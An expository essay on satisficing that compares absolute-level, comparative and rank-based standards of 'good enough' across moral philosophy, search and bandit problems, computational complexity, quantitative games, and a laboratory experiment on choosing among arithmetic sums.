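A flat that reaches a fixed level qualifies whatever the other flats are like. In his 1984 paper, Slote noticed that such a standard can be too lenient because it ignores the alternatives. A small benefit isn't enough when the agent could have produced a much larger one, so he suggested that "enough" might be a percentage of the best result available. His hotel manager would hardly have done enough for the stranded family by giving them only a bottle of water when fifty cabins were empty. According to the review *Satisficing*, one of the main problems for satisficers in ethics is whether "good enough" means an absolute minimum or depends on the options available at the time.

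Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, calls these two readings absolute-level and comparative satisficing. On his comparative reading, the agent must make some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement he can. Suppose the absolute level is 60 and the percentage is 90:

| Value now | Best the agent can reach | Absolute-level satisficing requires | Comparative satisficing requires |
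|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 60 | 66 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| 70 | 90 | 70 (no improvement) | 88 |

In the top row, neither view requires the agent to choose the best option. In the middle row, no available option reaches the level, and absolute-level satisficing requires as much as maximising does. In the bottom row, the situation is already good enough in absolute terms, so only the comparative view requires the agent to do anything.

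Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, turns such views into formulas. Satisficing consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Let *U*(*a*) be the value of what act *a* brings about, and *U*\* the value of the best available act. In the absolute-level version, which Rogers (2010) quotes in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, there is a number *n* such that an act is right if and only if

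*U*(*a*) ≥ *n* or *U*(*a*) = *U*\*.

One of Bradley's comparative versions uses a fixed distance from the best instead of a percentage. For some *n* greater than zero, an act is right if and only if

*U*(*a*) + *n* ≥ *U*\*.

The absolute-level formula takes little effort to apply only when some option reaches *n*. If none does, the agent has to examine every option to find that out, and the only right act is then the best one. Simon's satisficer avoids this by lowering the level as the search goes on.

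Bradley argues that every version he formulates is too permissive, because it lets an agent bring about a less good outcome in order to prevent a better one. With *n* = 60, for example, an agent could step in to hold a situation at 65 when it would have reached 90 if left alone. Rogers objects that Bradley takes Hurka to mean that an agent in a good enough situation need not do anything, when Hurka says only that the agent need not improve it. One could accept Hurka's claim and still forbid the agent to make things worse. In the version Rogers ends up defending, whether an option is good enough also depends on what the other options would achieve and how much effort they would take. This rules out more of the bad cases, but it requires the agent to know about the alternatives, which a fixed level did not.

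### Ninety per cent of what?

A percentage of the best option's total value is different from a percentage of the possible improvement. Suppose the tenant already has a flat that scores 90, and the best flat in the city scores 96. If she needs 90% of the best flat's value, the threshold is 86.4, so she could meet it by moving to a flat that scores 87, which is worse than her current one. Hurka's measure instead requires 90% of the possible 6-point improvement, which is 5.4 points, so she needs a flat that scores at least 95.4.

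Percentages of total value also depend on where the scale starts. If the tenant adds 100 points to every score, the ranking and the gaps between flats stay the same. But the best flat now scores 196, and 90% of that is 176.4, so a flat that failed with 77 points now passes with 177. Some scales, such as the number of lives saved, have a natural zero, but a score for how pleasant a flat is to live in probably doesn't.

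Defining "good enough" as a percentage of the best achievable value causes a worse problem when values are negative. Suppose a patient's condition is rated −100 and the best treatment would raise it to −10. If a treatment must reach 90 per cent of the best value, the threshold is −9, and even the best treatment fails.

Measuring improvement solves both problems, because the present situation serves as the zero. Let *s* be its value. An option worth *v* then makes a fraction

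(*v* − *s*)/(*U*\* − *s*)

of the largest possible improvement, assuming that some improvement is possible. Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves this fraction unchanged. For the patient, 90% of the possible improvement is 81 points, so a treatment that reaches −19 is enough.

Bradley's fixed distance from the best option also gives the same results when the scale's zero point moves, but its strictness depends on how widely the options' values range. An allowance of 10 points is strict when the values range over 1,000 points, but if they range over only 8, every option passes.

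Hurka thinks that comparative satisficing gives the wrong answer about pain even when the percentage is measured properly. It allows an agent who could relieve all of someone's intense pain without any sacrifice to relieve only a reasonable percentage of it, and an agent who could help many people in pain to help only some of them. Hurka finds both results unacceptable. He likes the absolute-level view better for pleasure and contentment, since nobody has a duty to make a contented person ecstatic. But it seems wrong to him for achievement, because someone with the talent of Bach or Einstein could reach any ordinary level with a small effort and would then have no duty to do more. Hurka responds to such cases by favouring maximising, whereas Slote adopted a percentage because he was worried about small benefits.

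### Why a share of the best takes a full search

Suppose the tenant has viewed 999 of the 1,000 flats, the best of them scores 81, and she doesn't know of any upper limit on scores. She still can't tell whether 81 is at least 90% of the best score among all 1,000. The last flat could score more than 81/0.9 = 90, so she has to view it too.

The same argument applies to any method of searching. Suppose a method stops before examining the whole list and returns an option worth *v*, with a guarantee that this is at least 90% of the value of the best option. Now imagine a second list, identical except that one unexamined option is worth more than *v*/0.9. The method would examine the same values in the same order, stop at the same point and return the same option with the same guarantee, but the option would now be worth less than 90% of the best. So a method whose guarantee holds whatever the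 values are must examine every option.

Choosing a lower percentage doesn't help, because even if the tenant asked for only 1% of the best, a single unseen flat could be worth more than a hundred times as much as the one she holds. The proof also covers Hurka's percentage of the possible improvement and Bradley's fixed distance from the best, since an unseen option could be so good that the one she holds fails either test. In the worst case, a comparative satisficer examines as many options as a maximiser.

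*U*\* causes the difficulty here, so a ratio without it may be much easier to check. *When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* proposes that an act should have a high enough ratio of utility to the burden it places on the agent. If the agent measures both against doing nothing, he can check an act by looking at its own benefits and burdens.

Accepting some risk of error barely shortens the search for a flat worth a given share of the best. If the tenant views flats in random order and stops after 950, she has a 95% chance of having seen the best flat, so the best one she has seen passes at least 95% of the time. No other method does much better. Suppose all 1,000 flats score 50, and a method views *m* of them on average before declaring one of them good enough. At least one flat then has at most an *m*/1,000 chance of being viewed. If that flat were instead worth 100, the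 method would still miss it with probability at least 1 − *m*/1,000, and would then choose a flat worth half as much as the best. Keeping the chance of error to 5% therefore requires *m* to be at least 950, which saves at most 5% of the viewings.

Statisticians study a harder version of this task, in which each look at an option gives only a noisy indication of its value. They call the options "arms", after the levers of slot machines, and the chooser estimates an arm's average reward by trying it repeatedly. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) describes the basic method of finding an arm within a distance ε of the best, with a chance of error of at most *p*. The chooser tries each of the *N* arms about log(*N*/*p*)/ε² times and takes the one with the best average. A cleverer method, Median Elimination, reduces the total to something proportional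 to

*N* log(1/*p*)/ε²,

which matches the known lower limit for the problem.

Under this formula, doubling the tolerance ε cuts the number of trials to a quarter. A comparative standard therefore saves work on each arm, because rougher estimates are enough to find an option close to the best. But the chooser still has to try every arm, so the number of trials remains proportional to *N*.

### Having a good option without being able to tell

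A person may find a good enough option long before she can know that it is good enough. In the city of 1,000 flats, suppose twenty score at least 86.4, which is 90% of the best flat's score. If the tenant views flats in random order, she reaches one of the twenty after about forty-eight viewings on average. From then on, the best flat she has seen always meets the comparative standard, but without further information she would have to view the remaining 952 or so to know that it does.

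*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) distinguishes between finding a good option and verifying that it is good when the options, or arms, are noisy. An algorithm that must stop and declare that its arm is within ε of the best needs at least *N* trials on average, however many of the *N* arms are that good. This minimum doesn't apply if the algorithm only has to start naming a good arm at some point and keep doing so, without announcing success. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) attributes the difference to verification, which requires trying every arm at least once.

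Having many good options therefore helps the chooser find one much more than it helps her prove that she has found one. If half the flats in the city were at least 90% as good as the best, she would probably find one of them within two viewings, but she would still have to view the whole list to be sure that she had.

### Ceilings and distributions

The proof assumes that an unseen option could have any value. A chooser who knows something about the limits on value may be able to stop much sooner.

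Suppose the tenant knows that no flat can score above 100. A flat that scores 90 is then within 90% of the best, whatever the other flats are like. With a known ceiling, she can treat the comparative standard as an ordinary aspiration level of 90, which takes about ninety-one viewings on average. (For some problems with structure, a computer can work out a useful ceiling without finding the best option, which is how many approximation algorithms guarantee their results.)

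A ceiling helps only if some option comes near it. In the worse city, where the best flat scores 60, the tenant can't rule out an unseen flat at 100 until she has viewed them all. She may see an acceptable flat scoring 58 early on, but she can't call it good enough until the end of her search.

She could also use the distribution of scores. Suppose she has viewed 100 of the 1,000 flats and the best scored 81. Her choice fails only if one of the other 900 scores above 90. If she knows that only one flat in 10,000 scores that high, the chance that none of the 900 does is 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 91%. She can then be fairly confident in her choice after a tenth of the viewings.

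But if one flat in 1,000 scores above 90, her confidence should be only 41%. She can hardly learn from her own viewings which rate is right, because at either rate she would probably have seen no such flat among the first 100. The calculation depends on how common exceptional options are, which is hard to learn from a short search. A tenant with years of records from a letting agency is in a much better position.

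### Acting rightly without knowing it

Slote could reply that this counting is irrelevant because his agent isn't trying to certify anything. She may do what seems good enough without asking whether it is the best she could do. The hotel manager takes the first suitable cabin, and her act may well be within 90% of the best even if she never considers the others.

This reply treats the percentage as a standard of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, rather than a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing an act. The two often differ. A doctor's treatment is right if it cures the patient without doing worse harm, but she may choose it by following a checklist that mentions neither cures nor harms. Similarly, the manager can make a habit of giving stranded guests the first clean cabin with enough beds, and the comparative standard can still determine whether she did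 enough.

The reply is sound, but whoever judges the act then has to do the evaluation. To confirm that the manager did enough, a judge has to know the value of the best cabin, which without other information means inspecting every one. Showing that she didn't do enough is easier, because the judge only has to find one cabin so good that the chosen one is worth less than 90% of it, and the first cabin inspected may be good enough to show this.

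The manager may never learn whether she acted rightly. That isn't absurd, since people often don't know all the effects of what they do. But it means she can't use the standard to decide when to stop looking. If she has seen one suitable cabin, she can't tell whether it is "within 90% of the best". She needs some other rule, such as a fixed list of requirements, and a reason to think that following it usually leads to acts that meet the standard.

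A maximiser can make the same reply. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) states the maximising view as the claim that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has more valuable consequences. This doesn't require anyone to list the alternatives. A maximiser could let the manager use the same habit with the cabins and say that she acted rightly if she happened to pick the best one. Separating the standard from the procedure therefore saves both the maximiser and the comparative satisficer from an endless search, so it gives the satisficer no advantage. The satisficer can still claim that his standard is less demanding, because more acts meet it.

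### A place in the ranking

Sampling saves far more when "good enough" means a place near the top of the ranking. An option drawn at random misses the top fraction *q* of the list with probability 1 − *q*. If the chooser makes *N* independent draws, all of them miss with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one is in the top fraction is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

For the top 1% (*q* = 0.01), 299 random draws give a 95% chance of at least one success, since the chance of having missed is still just over 5% after 298. The chooser doesn't need to know which draws are in the top 1%, because if any are, the best draw is one of them.

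The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the length of the list. For 1,000 flats, 299 viewings is nearly a third of the market, but 299 draws would also be enough for a million options or a billion. A stricter target needs roughly proportionally more draws, so reaching the top 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995.

This calculation is part of ordinal optimisation, which Ho and colleagues proposed in 1992 for designing systems such as factories, where testing one design may take a long simulation. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, call the relaxed target "goal softening". They note that aiming for the top 5% instead of the top 0.005% cuts the required sample about a thousandfold. With 1,000 random designs, the chance that none is in the top 5% is about 5 in 10²³.

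Noisy tests make good designs harder to identify, since the one that looks best may have scored well by luck. Lau and Ho therefore pick a group of promising designs for closer study. They note that the chance that the apparent best is the true best is often too small to be useful, but the chance that at least one of the apparent top 50 is truly in the top 50 can be close to one even when the noise is large.

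Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, study how to find any *k* arms from the top fraction ρ, within a small tolerance, when each trial of an arm gives a noisy reward. Compared with finding the best *k* of *n* arms, this can reduce the number of trials by a factor of up to ρ*n*/*k*, which is 10,000 for one arm from the top 1% of a million. Their results also cover infinite sets, where nobody could examine every arm.

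The saving depends on accepting some risk of error. To be certain that a flat is in the top ten of 1,000, the tenant must know that at least 990 others are no better, so she must view at least 991. The table gives the equivalent figures for an unstructured list of a million options, when the chooser doesn't know the highest possible value or how the values are distributed.

| Meaning of "good enough" | Options to examine for certainty | Options to examine for 95% confidence |
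|---|---|---|
| Reaches a fixed level | 1, once she has found one that does | 1, once she has found one that does |
| At least 90% of the best | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| In the top 1% | At least 990,001 | 299 |

The draws have to be random, with an equal chance for every option. Lau and Ho assume this and warn that it may not hold for every problem. A tenant who views the first 299 flats an agent shows her can't use the formula, because the agent may be keeping the best ones for other clients. A quantilizer that works from samples also relies on random draws, but its base distribution sets each option's chance of being drawn.

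### What a high rank can be worth

If one option in a million is worth 1,000 and none of the others is worth more than 1, then 9,999 of the 10,000 options in the top 1% are worth at most 0.1% of the best. A chooser who makes 299 random draws has about a 0.03% chance of drawing the best option. If she draws an option from the top 1%, it will almost certainly be one of the other 9,999, so she can meet a demanding standard of rank and still miss nearly all the available value.

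Lau and Ho stress that their method aims at the top percentage of designs, which can be very different from the top percentage of performance. If only the best of 10¹⁰ options will do, an option that just makes the top 1% is still 10⁸ places away. They recommend using ordinal optimisation to narrow the search before applying other methods. The good designs in the first sample may also share features that suggest where to look next. This can work very well, but only if the list of options has some structure.

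A standard based on rank can also be too strict. If all 1,000 flats score between 90 and 91, each scores at least 98.9% as high as the best. A tenant who insists on one of the top ten would reject 990 flats to gain less than a point.

Her standard would also change if someone added bad flats to the list. Suppose the city's landlords advertise 9,000 damp garages as flats. The list now has 10,000 entries, so the top 1% grows from ten flats to 100, and flats that failed before now pass. A fixed level of 80, or a standard of 90% of the best, would still pass the same flats, because no garage comes near the best option. A chooser who relies on rank therefore has to decide carefully what counts as an option, particularly when a computer can generate millions of useless ones.

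To convert a rank into a value, the chooser needs to know how quickly value falls from the best option to the worst. Lau and Ho plot the options' values in rank order as an "ordered performance curve". If the values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every option in the top 1% is worth about 99 or more. With the million options, the curve drops from 1,000 to 1 at the first step. Drawing the exact curve would require evaluating every option, but Lau and Ho think designers can often guess its general shape from rough tests or from what they already know about the problem. Rough tests on a few hundred random options would show most of the curve but probably miss a single exceptional option at the top.

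## Whether a good-enough option is easier to compute than the best

A delivery driver with twenty stops can make them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, which is far too many to list. But the routes are built from the same roads, unlike flats, which are separate items. Timetables are likewise built from lessons, and vanloads from parcels. A good method can use what it learns about the parts to rule out enormous numbers of options at once. For example, a satnav finds the shortest way between two addresses almost instantly, although the number of possible ways is astronomical.

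The size of the option set therefore doesn't determine how hard a problem is. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is never more than a constant times some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. Suppose a driver has sixty parcels, each with a weight and a value, and wants the most valuable load that stays within the van's weight limit. A method that took *n*³ steps would need 216,000 of them, while trying every combination of parcels would take 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. At a billion steps a second, the *n*³ method would finish in a fraction of a millisecond, and trying every combination would take about 36 years.

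No known method for this task, called the knapsack problem, always finds the best load in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method for the knapsack problem exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

### Twenty questions to the maximum

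A driver who satisfices needs only a load worth at least some level *k*. Finding one is not always much easier than finding the best load, because a method that could quickly tell whether such a load exists, for every *k*, could also quickly find the maximum.

Suppose all values are whole numbers of pounds and no load is worth more than £1,000,000. The driver first asks whether any load is worth at least £500,000. From the answer she knows which half of the range contains the maximum, and she splits that half with her next question. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, twenty questions are enough. If each "yes" comes with a load, the load from the last "yes" is the best one. If the method gives only a "yes" or "no", she can take parcels off the list one at a time, asking whether the rest can still reach the maximum and putting the parcel back if they can't. That takes sixty more questions.

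So if every question took polynomial time, finding the best load would too. This holds even for very large values, since a range up to 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 questions. Because finding the best load is NP-hard, answering the question at every level must also be NP-hard. The argument only rules out a method that is quick whatever level the driver sets. Particular levels can still be easy, since any parcel that fits will meet a level of £1, and no load can meet a level above the total value of all the parcels.

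The same argument limits how much computation satisficing saves in linear programming, which Simon used as a comparison. His example is a mobilisation plan that mustn't need more workers or steel-making capacity than the economy has. Simon's satisficing planner also requires the pay-off to reach a certain amount, and accepts any plan that meets all the limits. An optimiser could repeat this test, raising the required amount when some plan passes and lowering it when none does. Pay-offs here needn't be whole numbers, so the search may not reach the exact maximum, but twenty tests would narrow it down to a millionth of the original range.

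The satisficing planner therefore does about a twentieth of the work, which is useful. But linear programming already has polynomial-time methods for finding the best plan. In a problem where a single test could take 36 years, running it only once doesn't help.

### Satisficing as a theory of how people think

Psychologists face this difficulty when they describe thinking as solving an NP-hard problem. People make most everyday judgements in seconds, so they can't be solving large problems of this kind exactly. A common response is that people use a shortcut instead. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object that the shortcut solves a different problem, so it can't explain how people solve the original one.

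Suppose that, according to a theory, people pack the most valuable suitcase they can, and that they do this by packing the items with the highest value per kilo first. A traveller with a 10 kg limit has one 6 kg item worth 66 points and two 5 kg items worth 50 points each. Using this method, the traveller packs the 6 kg item, has no room for either of the others, and ends up with 66 points. The best suitcase holds the two 5 kg items and is worth 100 points. The theory therefore makes two incompatible predictions about what the traveller will pack.

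Van Rooij and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time shortcut for an NP-hard problem must give wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and write a program that checks the table first and uses the shortcut for everything else. That program would solve the problem exactly in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. The inputs on which the shortcut fails may still be rare among the cases people meet.

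They propose changing the theory to assume only that people solve some problem they could solve in the time they have. Satisficing is one possible change, but replacing "pack the best suitcase" with "pack a suitcase worth at least *k*" isn't enough. If people could do this for every list of items and every *k*, they could also find the best suitcase by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

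In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2018), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues consider the defence that people only behave *as if* they were optimising. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford had argued that birds fly without doing aerodynamic calculations, and that people facing complex choices may likewise rely on rules of thumb or satisficing. Van Rooij and colleagues examine five ways to understand "as if", including shortcuts and approximation, and conclude that none removes the problem of intractability.

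Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that if evolution supplied people with shortcuts that work well in their surroundings, the intractability moves from the person to evolution, which has to find those shortcuts among all the possible ones. An optimiser who leaves the hard calculations to a designer faces a similar problem.

### Levels that may fall, and problems full of good answers

These arguments concern the worst case and assume a fixed aspiration level. Simon's chooser can lower her level if she finds nothing that reaches it. A driver who starts at £900,000 and gradually lowers her level will always leave with some load. She avoids the intractable question because she doesn't have to prove that £900,000 is out of reach before settling for less, but she may lower her level much further than she needed to.

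Some problems also have so many good answers that a satisficer can rule out bad ones without setting a high level. Suppose a host has two dining rooms and a list of pairs of guests who don't get on. Finding the split that separates the most pairs is NP-hard. But she can seat the guests one at a time, putting each in the room that holds fewer of their enemies. This separates each new guest from at least half of their enemies who are already seated, so by the end at least half of all the pairs are apart. If half is good enough for her, the problem is easy however long the guest list is.

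Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, discuss programs that search for a sequence of steps to a goal. They argue that in most applications, finding the shortest sequence takes exponential time, while users would rather have a satisficing solution quickly. In large sliding-tile puzzles, for example, finding some solution is easy but finding the shortest is NP-hard. Hansson and Mayer still recommend a form of optimisation, using algorithms that try to maximise expected utility, which depends on more than the length of the solution.

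So satisficing is often much easier in practice, but this is partly because the problems involved have plenty of good answers. A chooser who faces a new kind of problem can't assume that it will have as many.

### Close to the best without finding it

When options share parts, a chooser can sometimes prove that an option is close to the best without knowing what the best is. Comparative satisficing is then more feasible than it seemed for an unstructured list of flats, where one unseen flat could always be good enough to put the chosen one below 90% of the best.

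Suppose a museum wants a guard at at least one end of every corridor. Guards stand at the junctions, and each can watch all the corridors that meet there. Finding the smallest number of guards is called the vertex cover problem, and it is NP-hard. A simple alternative is to pick any unwatched corridor, post guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is watched.

If the museum picks thirty corridors in this way, it uses sixty guards. No two of the thirty share a junction, because the guards at the ends of a picked corridor already cover every other corridor that meets it. No guard can therefore watch two of the thirty, so even the best arrangement needs at least thirty guards. Sixty is at most twice that minimum, and the same proof works for any museum.

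The museum now has an arrangement that uses sixty guards and knows that it needs at least thirty. If its budget allows only forty, it can't tell from this whether forty would be enough. Deciding whether a given number of guards is enough is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly.

For the driver's parcels, a polynomial-time method can get much closer to the best. One exact method builds a table showing, for every possible total value, the lightest set of parcels with that value. The table is manageable when values are small whole numbers, but a value with thirty digits would need an impossibly long one. The approximate method shortens the table by rounding. Let *v* be the value of the most valuable parcel, *n* the number of parcels, and ε the share of the best value that the driver is willing to lose. She measures every parcel in units of

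*K* = ε*v*/*n*,

rounding down, and then finds the best load for the rounded values.

Rounding takes less than *K* off each parcel, so it takes less than *nK* = ε*v* off any load. By the rounded values, the load she finds is worth at least as much as the truly best load, so its true value is at most ε*v* lower. If every parcel fits in the van on its own, the best load is worth at least *v*, so she loses at most a fraction ε of the best value.

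With fifty parcels and ε = 0.01, no parcel is worth more than 5,000 units and all fifty together are worth at most 250,000. Filling in the table takes about 50 × 250,000 = 12.5 million steps, which a computer can do in well under a second. The driver then has a load worth at least 99% of the best, no matter how many digits the values have.

Deciding whether a load worth at least £*k* exists is still NP-complete. Here the comparative standard takes less computation to meet than the absolute one, the reverse of the flats case. Absolute-level satisficing requires an exact answer, and a difference of £1 may change it. Halving the range doesn't make the approximate method exact, because the method can't reliably distinguish levels within 1% of each other. If it finds a load worth £990,000, the best load may be worth anything from that to £1,000,000.

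A satisficer with a fixed level can use this method too, if she accepts 1% less. Suppose she wants £900,000. If any load is worth that much, the method will find one worth at least £891,000. If it finds less, she knows £900,000 was impossible. The hard cases are those where she insists on a level within 1% of the maximum.

### When no fixed percentage is within reach

Other problems are as hard to approximate as to solve exactly. One is the general form of the travelling-salesman problem, in which someone has to visit every town once and return home at the lowest total cost. The cost of travelling between two towns can be any positive number, so a direct journey may cost more than a detour.

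Suppose a polynomial-time method guaranteed a tour costing at most 100 times the cheapest. It could then also decide whether a traveller can tour a set of towns, visiting each once, using only existing roads, which is an NP-complete problem. With fifty towns, for example, each pair joined by a road is assigned a cost of 1, and every other pair a cost of 5,001. If a tour by road exists, it costs 50, so the method must return a tour costing at most 5,000, which can't include a missing road. If the method returns a more expensive tour, no tour by road exists.

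The same trick works for any number of towns and for any ratio in place of 100, if the missing roads are made long enough. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant ratio. A satisficer whose level may fall can still take a tour immediately, because every order of the towns is a tour, but there is no limit on how much worse than the best it might be. If a direct journey is never longer than a detour, as with ordinary distances, polynomial-time methods can guarantee a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

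Even evaluating a single option can be intractable when its value depends on many uncertain events. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites two classic results about Bayesian networks, which describe how the probabilities of many events depend on one another. Cooper showed in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities from such a network can be NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximating them can be NP-hard too. A satisficer who accepts options by their expected value may need these probabilities to tell whether the first option is good enough.

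### Satisficing in games

*On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) gives a clear case in which satisficing has a proven advantage over a standard method of optimising. In these games, two players move a token between states, and each move has a whole-number weight. One player wants a low total weight and the other a high one. A discount factor makes later weights count for less. If it is 2, the second weight counts for half as much as the first, the third for a quarter, and so on for ever. Engineers use such games to plan for a machine that must do well whatever happens around it. Optimising means finding the lowest total that the machine can guarantee. Satisficing means finding out whether it can keep the total within a given threshold, such as its battery life.

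Value iteration, the usual way to optimise, solves the game for one move, then uses the answer to solve it for two moves, then three. Each round examines every possible move, and Bansal and colleagues prove that with a discount factor of at least 2, the number of rounds may have to grow in proportion to the number of states.

Value iteration can also test a threshold, stopping once it is clear which side the optimum lies on. If costs range from −5 to 5 and the discount factor is 2, ten rounds are enough unless the optimum is within about 0.02 of the threshold. When the threshold is very close to the optimum, though, testing it can take as many rounds as optimising. Bansal and colleagues conclude that satisficing in this way has no advantage in the worst case.

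Their faster method tracks whether the total is heading above or below the threshold. Suppose the machine must keep its total to 3 or less. The method subtracts 3 from the first cost to get a gap. After each further move, it doubles the gap and adds the new cost. If the first two costs are 5 and 4, the gap goes from 2 to 8. Future costs can make up for a gap of at most 5, since 5/2 + 5/4 + 5/8 + … = 5, so the total will end above 3. If the gap falls to −5 or below, the total can't end above 3. While neither outcome is certain, the gap is a whole number from −4 to 5, so the method only has to store one of ten values.

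The machine satisfices if it can always keep the gap from getting too high. Checking this takes time proportional to

(|*V*| + |*E*|) × μ × *n*,

where |*V*| is the number of states, |*E*| the number of possible moves, μ the largest cost and *n* the length of the threshold when written out in a suitable form. For fixed costs and a fixed threshold, doubling the size of the game therefore only doubles the work.

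This is consistent with the halving argument, because the optimum here can be a fraction with an enormous denominator, and finding it exactly may take far more than twenty questions. In a game with 1,000 states and a discount factor of 2, it could take about 4,000 halvings, and the thresholds would become longer and slower to test. The extra computation needed to get from "good enough" to "best" grows with the size of the game, so stopping at one threshold can save a lot of it.

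Bansal and colleagues tested the new method against optimising by value iteration on 291 games with 3 to more than 50,000 states, a discount factor of 2 and randomly assigned costs. The new method was faster and solved more games, while value iteration solved none with 200 or more states. The new method also took about the same time at every threshold, whereas value iteration slowed sharply when the threshold was near the optimum. Part of the gap may come from the exact arithmetic that the value-iteration programs used to avoid rounding errors, since the new method needs only whole numbers. The tests also compared the new method only with value iteration, not with every way to optimise.

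The proven advantage also depends on the size of the costs and on the discount factor. The work grows in proportion to the largest cost, so costs in the millions would make the method very slow unless the designer scaled them down. The discount factor must be a whole number, because otherwise the gap can take infinitely many values. Even the smallest whole-number factor, 2, makes a machine very short-sighted, since the tenth move counts less than 1/500 as much as the first.

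*Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot that collects groceries while keeping its distance from a shopper. With a whole-number discount factor, the robot takes the immediate reward and ends up trapped. The paper's method allows factors such as 1.5 or 1.125 by rounding the gap down. Any strategy the method returns meets the threshold, but it may fail to find one when the threshold is very close to the best the robot can achieve. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because halving the distance between the discount factor and 1 quadruples the number of gap values to track.

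Satisficing can also make sense in games that have no best strategy. In another of their examples, a player gets a positive reward in one state and a negative reward in another, but must keep returning to the bad state forever. Delaying the next return always improves the total, so there is no best time to go back. The player can still reach a threshold slightly below what they would get by never returning.

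When outcomes depend on chance, a good-enough option can be harder to compute than the best one. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) study a single player whose moves have random results in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*. Maximising the average discounted total is a standard calculation. But if the player gets 1 for some totals and 0 for all others, finding the best strategy can be PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

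In the proof, a player chooses whether to add the first number on a list to a total, a coin flip determines whether the second is added, and the two alternate down the list. The player has to hit a target exactly, however the coin lands. This is stricter than satisficing, which requires only *at least* a certain total. A player who wanted at least the target would add every number she could. The proof therefore shows that an all-or-nothing scale can be harder to work with than an average, but it doesn't show that a minimum level is harder than an average. The paper also gives an exact method for maximising the chance of reaching a minimum level when the discount factor is a whole number. The method's running time grows with the size of the rewards.

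For other discount factors, we can at least check a fixed strategy. In *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) consider a process that moves at random between a finite number of states, which is what remains once the player has settled on a strategy with limited memory. Following the process for a limited number of moves shows that some totals will end above the level and others below it, but a total heading exactly for the level stays undecided however many moves we follow. The researchers calculate the probability of landing exactly on the level and allow for it separately. They can then estimate the chance of exceeding the level to any desired precision, though choosing the best strategy is a further problem.

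## How much value is lost by stopping early

If a chooser knows her options and the odds, we can work out the best policy and measure how far satisficing falls short of it. Otherwise, we can only compare satisficing with other imperfect rules, some of which do worse.

Florian Artinger, Gerd Gigerenzer and Perke Jacobs build their review *Satisficing* around the distinction between risk and uncertainty. They define risk as a situation where the chooser knows every option, every possible outcome and the probability of each, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, she can't list everything that might happen in advance. Their example, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage, is someone planning a picnic.

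They conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising under risk, because a chooser who has all the facts gains nothing by ignoring some of them. A tenant who already knows the scores of all 1,000 flats but treats every flat above 80 as equally good may choose one that scores lower than the best. If she still has to search, her loss may be very small, depending on how far her aspiration level is from the reservation value.

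### Choosing between sums

In a laboratory experiment published in 2011, Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin measured how much value students lost by stopping early. The students chose among sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", each worth its answer in dollars. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 sums, with either three or seven additions and subtractions in each. The average sum was worth about $4. The students saw a graph of how the values were distributed before they started, so they were choosing under risk.

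In the first version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best sum 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of the highest value on the screen.

Final choices don't show how someone searched. Almost any choice is consistent with satisficing if the researcher can assume that the student saw that option first and found it good enough. So the second version also recorded interim choices. The 76 students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. The computer counted whatever they had selected at a random moment, which was revealed only afterwards. This gave students a reason to select a better sum as soon as they found one.

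A student who works out one sum at a time and remembers the best should switch only to a higher value. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten switches were to a higher value. Dean and his colleagues then took the 68 students whose switches were clearly not random and estimated the value at which these students stopped searching on each kind of screen. The students' decisions to stop or continue matched these estimates about 86% of the time with the short sums and 78% with the long ones, compared with 50% if they had stopped at random.

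The table gives the losses from the first version and the estimated levels from the second.

| Sums on screen | Operations in each | Missed the best | Average loss | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.84 |

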